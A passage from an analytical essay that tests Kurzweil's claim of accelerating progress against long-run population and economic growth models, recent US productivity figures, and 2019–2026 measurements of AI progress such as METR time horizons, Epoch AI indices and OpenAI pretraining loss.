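| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |

In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an update in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead in 1994. A physicist's blog post, *End of the world in 2026?*, estimates that it fell below the formula's curve around 2000. The growth rate of world population had peaked thirty years earlier, at about 2 percent in the late 1960s, and has since fallen below 1 percent, whereas the formula required it to keep rising. Population stayed above the curve only because it had grown faster in the 1950s and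 1960s than the formula predicted. The growth rate is therefore a better indicator of a change in trend than the population level, which can match a failed formula for decades.

### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for this kind of growth in 1993. He assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. A plough design, unlike a plough, does not wear out or run short when more farmers use it. The growth rate of technology (A) is then proportional to the number of people (L):

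(dA/dt)/A = g × L

Kremer also assumed that people turned any extra food into extra children until income was back at subsistence. If better technology raises the population that the land can feed, and population grows m times as fast as technology, then

(dL/dt)/L = m × g × L

A population twice as large therefore has twice the growth rate, which produces a hyperbola. Kremer checked this against population estimates going back a million years. A reader commenting on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* notes that the fit is good until a couple of centuries ago, when people stopped turning economic gains into more children. Kremer revised the model to allow for this.

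He also devised a test that did not depend on the shape of a curve. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If people are the source of ideas, the regions that started with more people should have advanced further by the time Europeans reached the other four. In 1500, the five regions' ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by initial population.

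The probability of a perfect match by chance is 1 in 120. But the bigger regions also had more kinds of crops and animals and more societies that could learn from one another, so population may not be the whole explanation.

In Kremer's model, unlike in Kurzweil's theory, growth speeds up because technology increases the number of inventors, and it stops speeding up when that number stops growing. Thousands of years of acceleration are therefore weak evidence that better tools alone can keep progress accelerating.

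### Roodman's statistical fit

Roodman applied similar reasoning to gross world product, the combined output of all countries, since 10,000 BC. He added random shocks, so his model gives a range of likely outcomes for each date instead of a single value. Most of the historical estimates fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these ranges, which he took as a good fit.

The model may fit the historical data too well. With the right amount of randomness, only about a fifth of the estimates would fall in that middle band. One possible reason for the close fit is that the historical series is smoother than history was, because scholars have filled long gaps between a few rough estimates.

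When Roodman extended the model, output almost always became infinite, with a median date of 2047. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the model gives even odds of world growth reaching 30 percent a year by 2043. Vox quotes Roodman as saying that an economic explosion, most plausibly through AI, "wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big". He also saw the model's tendency to explode as a sign that human history is unstable.

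The dates at which fitted growth curves become infinite depend heavily on the data fitted. Nielsen (2018), in *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures*, fitted simple hyperbolas to world population and world GDP. The population curve becomes infinite around 2045, and the GDP curve in 1979. Nielsen finds that actual GDP began to diverge from its curve around 1950 and has since settled into slower, exponential growth.

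The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double each time, using estimates by the economist Bradford DeLong. The last column below converts these doubling times into growth rates.

| Doubling ended in | Years it took | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 1570 | 600 | 0.1% |
| 1765 | 200 | 0.35% |
| 1860 | 100 | 0.7% |
| 1900 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1940 | 40 | 1.7% |
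| 1960 | 20 | 3.5% |
| 1975 | 15 | 4.7% |
| 1995 | 20 | 3.5% |

The next doubling took more than twenty years. Output clearly accelerated over the long run, but even in its best three centuries it accelerated far more slowly than the strong reading of Kurzweil's claim requires. The growth rate doubled about every eighty years between the doubling that ended in 1765 and the one that ended in 1975, and it has fallen since. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise concludes that the long-run trend points to enormous acceleration but that growth in the last half-century has lagged far behind it.

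### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

The economist Robin Hanson reads the same history as a series of stages. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits two million years of output with three kinds of economy, each growing at its own constant rate. Output doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and about every 900 years under farming. In a later essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson put the industrial doubling time at about fifteen years and expected it to fall towards six.

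A change between such stages can look like continuous acceleration. Suppose industry makes up 1 percent of an economy and doubles every 15 years, while farming makes up the rest and doubles every 900 years. Each sector grows at a constant rate, but the growth rate of the whole economy rises from 0.12 percent a year to 2.3 percent a century later, when industry is nearly half of the economy. Growth then levels off at about 4.6 percent.

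Hanson's account fits steady modern growth better than a hyperbola does, and it allows for another jump. If a new stage sped up growth as much as earlier ones did, output would double in days or weeks. Hanson says the data only "weakly" suggest this, which is fair, since they contain just two such changes. He also forecast that the doubling time in the present stage would fall to six years, but world output has been doubling about every twenty years, with no sign of approaching the forecast rate.

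Historical data can hardly settle which account is right. DeLong's early figures combine population estimates with crude guesses at income per person, so they are not independent evidence. If the estimate for the year 1 is wrong by a factor of two, output might have quadrupled by the year 1000 or not grown at all. In a discussion of the post *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman conceded that "the data are so bad" that sophisticated mathematics may add little to ordinary argument.

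Even supporters of smooth acceleration disagree about the Industrial Revolution. Nielsen finds that it did not change the path of growth, while growth at that time was faster than Roodman's model can easily explain. The best-supported conclusion is that growth is far faster now than in 1500. It is uncertain whether the growth rate rose steadily or mostly in one long jump.

### A century of steady growth

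Records since the late nineteenth century are much better, and they show little acceleration in the richest economies. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870. On a logarithmic chart, income per person follows a nearly straight line, despite two world wars, the Great Depression and the arrival of electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers.

In 1995 Charles Jones used this steadiness to argue that φ, the returns to existing knowledge, is below 1. The number of researchers had risen exponentially for decades. If φ were 1, growth should have sped up as a result, but it had not.

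His argument implies that growth could slow. Jones and his colleagues later found a φ of −2.4 for the whole US economy, which means that technology grows a little less than a third as fast as research effort. Effort has grown by about 4.3 percent a year, which gives technological growth of 1.3 percent. If effort grew by only 1 percent a year, technological growth would eventually fall to 0.3 percent. Slower population growth makes this a real possibility, unless AI takes over enough of the research.

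The economist Robert Gordon thinks a slowdown has already happened. He argues that electricity, running water and the combustion engine transformed daily life in ways that can't be repeated, and that computers have changed much less of it. By his estimates, US total factor productivity has grown about a third as fast since 1970 as it did between 1920 and 1970.

Gordon's figures also contain the best evidence for acceleration in modern times. Productivity growth rose from the late nineteenth century to a peak in the 1950s. An observer in 1955 could reasonably have thought that progress was speeding up, but the acceleration did not continue over the next half-century.

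### Nordhaus tests for a singularity

William Nordhaus looked for early signs of an explosion in economic growth, which might have begun even though growth is slow today. In his model, computers and software improve at a constant rate, and firms can use them in place of workers. Growth in the model then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch to whichever becomes cheaper.

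If the elasticity is below 1, firms spend a falling share of their money on computers as computers get cheaper. The economy then becomes limited by human labour, and better computers matter less and less. If the elasticity is above 1, computers take a growing share of spending until they do nearly all the work. Output then depends on machines alone, and machines produce more machines:

growth rate of the machine stock = s × c × A

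Here s is the share of output that people invest, c is a constant and A is how productive each machine is. If A grows by 10 percent a year, the economy's growth rate eventually grows by almost 10 percent a year too.

What Nordhaus calls a singularity is a double exponential, the curve that Kurzweil fitted to computers, so output stays finite at every date. The strong reading of Kurzweil's claim requires the growth rate to double every decade, and for that machines would have to improve by about 7 percent a year. They have easily done that, so the strong reading depends on whether machines can replace people.

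Nordhaus first examined 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. He found that people tended to spend a slightly smaller share of their money on the categories whose prices fell fastest, which lowered overall growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He notes that electronics cannot replace food, however much people like their iPhones.

The table combines Nordhaus's tests of production. Most come from *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017). The tests of capital prices and wages come from a first draft (Nordhaus 2015), and the wage result comes from the summary, *Are we approaching the singularity?*

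| Expected sign | What US data show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms readily replace labour with capital (elasticity above 1) | Elasticity close to 1 | Unclear |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Peak in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | No |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Up by nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Yes, but slowly |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Slow decline since 1960 | No |
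| Information technology dominates the capital stock | Growing share | Yes, but slowly |
| Prices of capital goods fall faster and faster | Same or slower decline in the latest decade | No |
| Wages grow faster and faster | Slower growth | No |
| Unmeasured computer improvements raise productivity elsewhere | No broad acceleration outside information technology | No |

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital receives about 80 percent of all income. At the recent pace, that would happen around 2100. Information technology would take more than a century to reach the same share of the capital stock.

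These dates are rough because they come from extending slow trends in a straight line, while the model predicts that the trends will accelerate. Growth in the simulation takes about seventy years to exceed the chart's range, so weak early signs do not rule out an explosion later. Critics discussing that summary add that Nordhaus relies on a few decades of data and a model with strong assumptions. However, Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that progress was *already* doubling every decade, and the tests are much stronger evidence against that claim than against a future explosion.

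### Why growth stopped speeding up

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, offers a plausible explanation for both the long acceleration and the steady century. It starts from the feedback between people and ideas in Kremer's model. After about 1880, richer families in developed countries began to have fewer children. New ideas still raised output, but the extra output made people richer instead of more numerous, so the feedback weakened.

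This explains why Roodman's model goes wrong when it does. Models of its kind imply that world output should already be growing by about 7 percent a year, about twice the actual rate. Davidson's version, which starts from the actual rate, predicts explosive growth about forty years later.

AI could restore the feedback. If machines could do everything that workers do, an economy could use its output to build more workers, including researchers. As in Ord's example, growth could then speed up even if ideas kept getting harder to find.

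Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year for the world economy. A growth rate that started at about 3 percent and doubled every decade would reach 30 percent in 33 years. The main objection, which Thorstad also raises, is that a few slow steps, such as clinical trials, building permits or care that people want from a human, could hold back everything else. Davidson takes this seriously, but replies that the rewards for removing such obstacles would be enormous and that a single country could go first.

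Another objection is that growth of 30 percent a year is far beyond anything on record, since even China's economy never sustained more than about 10 percent. But growth of 3 percent would have looked just as unrealistic in 1400, when the world economy grew by perhaps 0.3 percent a year. Economists surveyed about long-run growth were much more sceptical than Davidson. All of them thought it at least 90 percent likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. But the survey gave them growth rates only from the twentieth century and had no question about advanced AI.

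Growth may have stopped accelerating because ideas became harder to find rather than because families became smaller. Davidson thinks falling birth rates mattered more, since in many growth models growth would have kept accelerating if the population had grown fast enough. That conclusion depends on the models and can't be tested by experiment.

Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 30 percent in one part of his report and at more than 10 percent in another. Without advances in AI that could drive it, he expects growth to slow as population growth does. Growth would not continue steadily in either case, and the acceleration that Kurzweil described would still be missing from the twentieth century.

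### American productivity in 2026

The latest figures are good but not unusual by historical standards. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, reports that output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew at an annualized rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. The first estimate was 3.6 percent. Mutikani's *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) notes that quarterly figures are volatile and that economists expect heavy spending on AI to bring significant gains.

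| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

The current growth rate is almost exactly the average since 1947. A supporter of Kurzweil could point out that it is 50 percent higher than in the previous business cycle, and that the growth rate would double about every fifteen years if that increase continued. But the previous cycle began with a financial crisis and was unusually weak. Manufacturing productivity has grown by only 0.3 percent a year since 2019.

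Output per hour also rises when companies buy more equipment, even if technology does not improve, so the recent increase may partly reflect spending on data centres. It is too early to say how much comes from AI itself.

One of Nordhaus's indicators has moved further towards his singularity. Workers received 52.7 percent of business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The remaining 47.3 percent went mainly to the owners of capital. At the pace Nordhaus measured, this non-labor share would still not reach 80 percent until about 2096.

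### A thousandfold rise that income does not show

Even on the weaker reading of Kurzweil's claim, the yearly *gain* should rise about a thousandfold in a century. The table shows how much it would rise at the growth rates in the economic records.

| Measure | Growth per year | Yearly gain doubles every | Rise in yearly gain over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker reading of the claim | 7.2% | 10 years | 1,000-fold |
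| World output, early twenty-first century | 3.5% | 20 years | 31-fold |
| US output per hour since 1947 | 2.2% | 32 years | 9-fold |
| US income per person since 1870 | 2% | 35 years | 7-fold |
| US TFP, 1949–2014 | 1.3% | 54 years | 4-fold |

None of the economic measures comes close. The strong reading fits the data even less well, because it requires the percentage growth rate to rise a thousandfold over a century. If US income per person was growing by 2 percent a year in 2000, and that rate had doubled every decade since 1900, growth in 1900 would have been 0.002 percent a year. Income would then have risen by only a third over the century, whereas it actually rose about sevenfold.

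The most obvious defence is that official figures understate improvements. They do in several sectors, including mobile phones, as Nordhaus agrees, but the error would have to be enormous. If true income per person had grown a thousandfold during the twentieth century, an American with $40,000 in 2000 would have had the equivalent of about $40 a year in 1900, which is too little to buy enough food. Food, housing and clothing made up most of what people bought in 1900, and none of them has become a thousand times better.

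The error would also have to keep growing. If statisticians missed 1 percentage point of growth every year, their figures would be too low but would still show any acceleration. To hide a growth rate that doubled from 2 percent to 4 and then 8, their error would have to grow from zero to 2 points a year and then 6.

Delays in the spread of technology also fail to explain why economic growth has not doubled every decade. If every invention took forty years to affect output, growth in 2000 would reflect the technology of 1960, but it would still double every decade. Only lengthening delays could prevent that doubling, and countries have been adopting new technologies sooner.

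The better defence is that income and technology are different things. Computing can improve by 50 percent a year and have little effect on GDP if people spend only 2 percent of their money on it. Nordhaus's results show how this happens. When one field progresses rapidly, the slow parts of the economy determine the overall growth rate. Steady income growth therefore does not refute Kurzweil's claim about computers, or a claim that engineers invent new methods more often than they used to.

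It does count heavily against his claim about the *overall* rate of progress, if progress means improvement in what people can make and buy. A supporter could instead measure progress by inventions or technical capabilities. But then a thousandfold rise in the rate of progress would not imply that people's lives change a thousand times faster, because on this view much of the rise has already happened without any such effect.

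## Measurements of AI progress since 2019

Output and productivity data cannot yet show much about AI, so measurements of AI's own progress are the closest thing to a current test of Kurzweil's theory that better tools speed up the making of still better tools. Companies release new models every few weeks, and researchers test many of them on the same tasks, so there are far more data points than for engines or crops. AI can also do some of the work of improving AI, so if the theory is right, AI should be one of the first fields where progress speeds up.

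### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit organization that tests AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Each AI model gets six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results. It has this form:

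chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For example, if β is 1 and h is one hour, the model succeeds on 80 percent of fifteen-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for the tasks, and models usually finish several times faster. It does not mean that a model can do half of what a professional does in two hours at work, because the tasks are self-contained and software can check the answers, while most jobs involve colleagues, background knowledge and goals that are hard to score. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers who have never seen the project.

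In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the estimates using 228 tasks instead of 170, and found faster recent growth.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
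|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023–2025 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024–2025 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The growth rate of the horizon more than doubled in about two and a half years, measured from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last. Under the strong reading of Kurzweil's claim, in which the growth rate doubles every decade, the doubling time would have fallen only from 196 days to about 165. None of the long records of computers, weapons or economic output shows growth accelerating as fast as the horizon's did.

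However, the size of the speed-up depends on the choice of tasks. With the new set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, which steepened the trend although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and the lengths of the rest are estimates. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, was estimated at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes, a range of about two doublings.

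When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If the horizon of Opus 4.5 had doubled every 196 days since its release, the best models would now have a horizon of about 20 hours. Doubling every 131 days would give 39 hours, and doubling every 89 days would give about 100. These forecasts differ by a factor of five, but all three exceed the 16 hours that the tasks could measure reliably.

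On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

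### Epoch AI's comparison of curves

METR chose its exponential by checking how well each curve fitted past data, which favours flexible curves. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used a harder test. It fitted each curve only to earlier AI models and measured its error on models released in the next six months, then added one more model to the data and repeated the process.

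The study used four measures of ability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score
- the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon
- an index of mathematical ability, built from several sets of competition and research problems
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. They ranged from a straight line, the slowest-growing, to a hyperbola, the fastest, and included a line that bends once, a quadratic and an exponential. For the time horizon, the study used the logarithm, so a straight line means that the horizon in hours grows exponentially, and an exponential curve means that it grows double-exponentially, the pattern Kurzweil fitted to computers.

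Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of the four measures. Two straight lines forecast them best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024, started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Curves that bend upwards forecast almost as well, so Epoch AI could not say exactly how fast growth is now.

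Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line forecast them best. In this benchmark, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained models for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so its analysis could have missed a change in pace.

The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in those fields, so developers can train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check, and METR's later results on judgment suggest the same. The three measures also overlap, because the general index includes mathematics problems, so they amount to fewer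 than three independent confirmations.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Developers have a much older measure of their own. Before a language model learns to solve problems or hold conversations, it goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text, called a token, in a huge collection of documents. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to score the result. Take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average:

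loss = −average of ln(p)

A lower loss, also known as log-perplexity, means better prediction. Companies usually keep this number secret, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the scores of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on unseen code from OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers use such scores as a shared measure for safety standards.

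GPT-3.5 had a log loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a model that produced the recent breakthroughs in mathematics had about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These losses correspond to a rise in the typical probability given to the correct next token, from 37 percent to 40 and then 47 percent.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR fitted two straight lines to these scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. They note that standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of the model and its training, would suggest a slowdown. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports that METR puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on the fit (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet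 mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

The ratio is so large partly because loss barely fell in the earlier years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. Loss fell much more just before that, by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to GPT-4 in March 2023, so a fair comparison of 2026 with the past depends on whether the slow years after GPT-4 were typical.

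The blogger gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research all at once. If so, the loss curve would show a company catching up, and AI need not have sped up the research.

Measurement may also explain part of the pattern. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and progress in 2023 and 2024 would look smaller than it was. Mowshowitz says the chart may not correct for this, and reports that Toby Ord suspects its shape could be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of unseen code is small.

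Anthropic's own loss curve, published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), allows a partial check. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat.

Loss also doesn't measure what models learn after pretraining. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning.

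The two kinds of record therefore show the acceleration in different years. Capability scores began improving faster in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was flat. Loss began improving faster in early 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break then. Techkoll describes a possible explanation that three METR researchers offered on 5 December: models also differ in how well they use the text they write while working on a problem, and progress in that skill can raise test scores even when loss hardly changes. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it makes a sevenfold speed-up in loss much weaker evidence of a similar speed-up in AI as a whole.

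### AI at work on AI research

Kurzweil's theory requires AI to speed up the next round of research, but a company can also speed up by spending more or by finding one very good idea.

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports, METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the increase. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.)

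Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, Mowshowitz says METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes wishful thinking an unlikely explanation for the result.

A rougher estimate in METR's *Notes* is consistent with this. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this makes each researcher a little more than twice as productive. The gain is far smaller than eightfold because code is only one ingredient of research. *Notes* also reports that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a well-known automated programming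 test.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

These numbers come from real work, which makes them more relevant than test scores, but staff choose which tasks to give the agents. The rise from 23 to 46 percent understates the progress if staff gave the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, and overstates it if staff learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

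The writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same data to argue against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He compared the length of tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length predicted from the same models' test scores. The predicted length was 33 times the actual length at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. His figures imply that the actual length was only about twelve minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He also found that the length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.

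This is a strong objection to reading METR's hours as hours of ordinary work, a reading METR advises against. It is weaker evidence about growth, because it covers only four months. Naam also discusses the objection that some real requests are impossible. If more than a fifth were impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach an 80 percent success rate, however short the task.

### How much depends on the unit

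All of these measures rise, but whether the rise is steady, exponential or faster depends on the scale. For example, OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, but it can double only once more because it cannot exceed 100 percent. The odds of success (successes per failure), which have no upper limit, nearly tripled over the same period, from 0.30 to 0.85.

The ECI has a related problem. Epoch AI describes the model behind its mathematics index, which works like the ones used for school examinations:

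chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. As with chess ratings, each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, so a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in odds.

The starting point of such a scale is also arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the mathematics index, a rise of 15 percent. Had it chosen 30 and 50, the same progress would be a rise of 67 percent. The percentage growth rate of such an index therefore has no meaning, and nobody can test whether it doubles every decade.

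Loss cannot reach zero, because a model would then have to predict every token of code it had never seen with complete certainty. At the 2026 pace, loss would fall from 0.76 to zero in less than five years, so the fall must slow long before then. That slowdown would not necessarily mean that models were improving less in ways that matter. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, a gap smaller than one year's fall at the earlier, slower rate.

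Hours of human work are the most defensible unit for measuring AI progress because they have a price, but equal increases in hours don't always reflect equal increases in ability. A model that could match experts on tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon but only finite ability. The time horizon could therefore grow hyperbolically while the underlying skill improved at a steady pace, because a two-month task requires few skills that a one-month task doesn't.

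METR (2026) found the same limit in another unit, the budget above which people outperform AI agents on a problem. Agents currently do better on small budgets and people do better on large ones. Once agents do better on every budget, there will be no such threshold to measure.

The objection means that a claim such as "AI ability grows exponentially" needs a unit, but not that the acceleration is an illusion. The choice of scale could explain the break in 2024 only if the scales for general ability, task length and mathematics all overstated gains at the same point. This is possible, since the same companies choose what to train for and the tests share many kinds of question. But the choice of scale is a less likely explanation for a change that appears in hours of work as well as in test points.

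### One step or a rising rate

A growth rate that doubles once leads to much less growth than one that keeps doubling. Suppose a capability doubles twice a year until a new training method raises that to four times a year. Over the next five years, the capability grows about a million-fold if the rate stays at four doublings a year, and more than a trillion-fold if the rate doubles again every two years.

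Reasoning training could easily have been a one-time gain. Reinforcement learning used very little computing power at first, so developers could scale it up much faster than pretraining. Once it takes a large share of a company's computing budget, that faster growth has to end. The time horizon would then double at its old rate again, but from a higher level.

The blogger nostalgebraist made a version of this argument in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running comment thread, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the fastest company should now be improving at about four times the original rate, but each company seems to have doubled its speed only once. Anthropic's acceleration could then have come from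 reasoning training, a year late.

A related argument is that the apparent acceleration is just one jump, at Claude Mythos. Mowshowitz replies that a jump fits the public models but not the unreleased ones that METR also saw. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. The same few points are thus compatible with either a doubled rate or a jump and a smaller increase in the rate.

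Epoch AI's published scores show how easily a trend can appear in so little data. The list of record-setting models from March 2025 to March 2026 includes these:

| Model | Date | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 |

Splitting the period at GPT-5 gives a rise of 15 points a year both before and after, which means no acceleration. Splitting it two months later, at GPT-5 Pro, gives 11 points a year before and 20 after, so the rate of progress seems to have nearly doubled.

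Telling the two patterns apart takes at least three growth rates, one from before the change and two from after it. The number of models needed depends on how fast the rate is rising. Nine models set records in those eleven months, and on average they lie about one point from a straight line. The figures below show how many models it would take for a standard statistical test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rising rate. They assume that later models keep appearing at nine a year with the same scatter, and that the index is rising by 15 points a year halfway through the period.

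| Growth rate doubles every | Record-setting models needed | Years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 17 | 1.9 |
| 5 years | 24 | 2.7 |
| 10 years | 32 | 3.6 |

Evidence of further acceleration has to come from after the step in late 2024. If the rate doubled every year or two, that should be visible by now. The ECI has shown no new break this year, which counts against such fast doubling, although unreleased models could change that. A doubling every decade, which Kurzweil's strong reading requires, could not be distinguished from a single step until about the middle of 2028. The wait will probably be longer, because models from the same company tend to fall on the same side of the trend, so each one provides less information.

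The loss record is even shorter. The rate increased in February 2026, so only models from the past ten months provide evidence for the faster rate. That is enough to detect a change, but not to tell whether the rate is still rising.

### Spending, algorithms and feedback

AI improves because developers use more computing power and find algorithms that need less of it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the gain from better algorithms. Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold.

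Developers have also trained their largest models each year with three to four times as much computing power as the year before. Computing per dollar has risen only about 50 percent a year, so most of this growth comes from larger budgets, which must have grown two- to nearly threefold a year. At that pace, a billion-dollar training run becomes a trillion-dollar one in seven to ten years. Growth in spending can explain rapid progress for a while, but it cannot keep progress accelerating for decades, and better algorithms would eventually have to do that on their own.

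Whether they can is the question behind talk of an "intelligence explosion". Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the usual test:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

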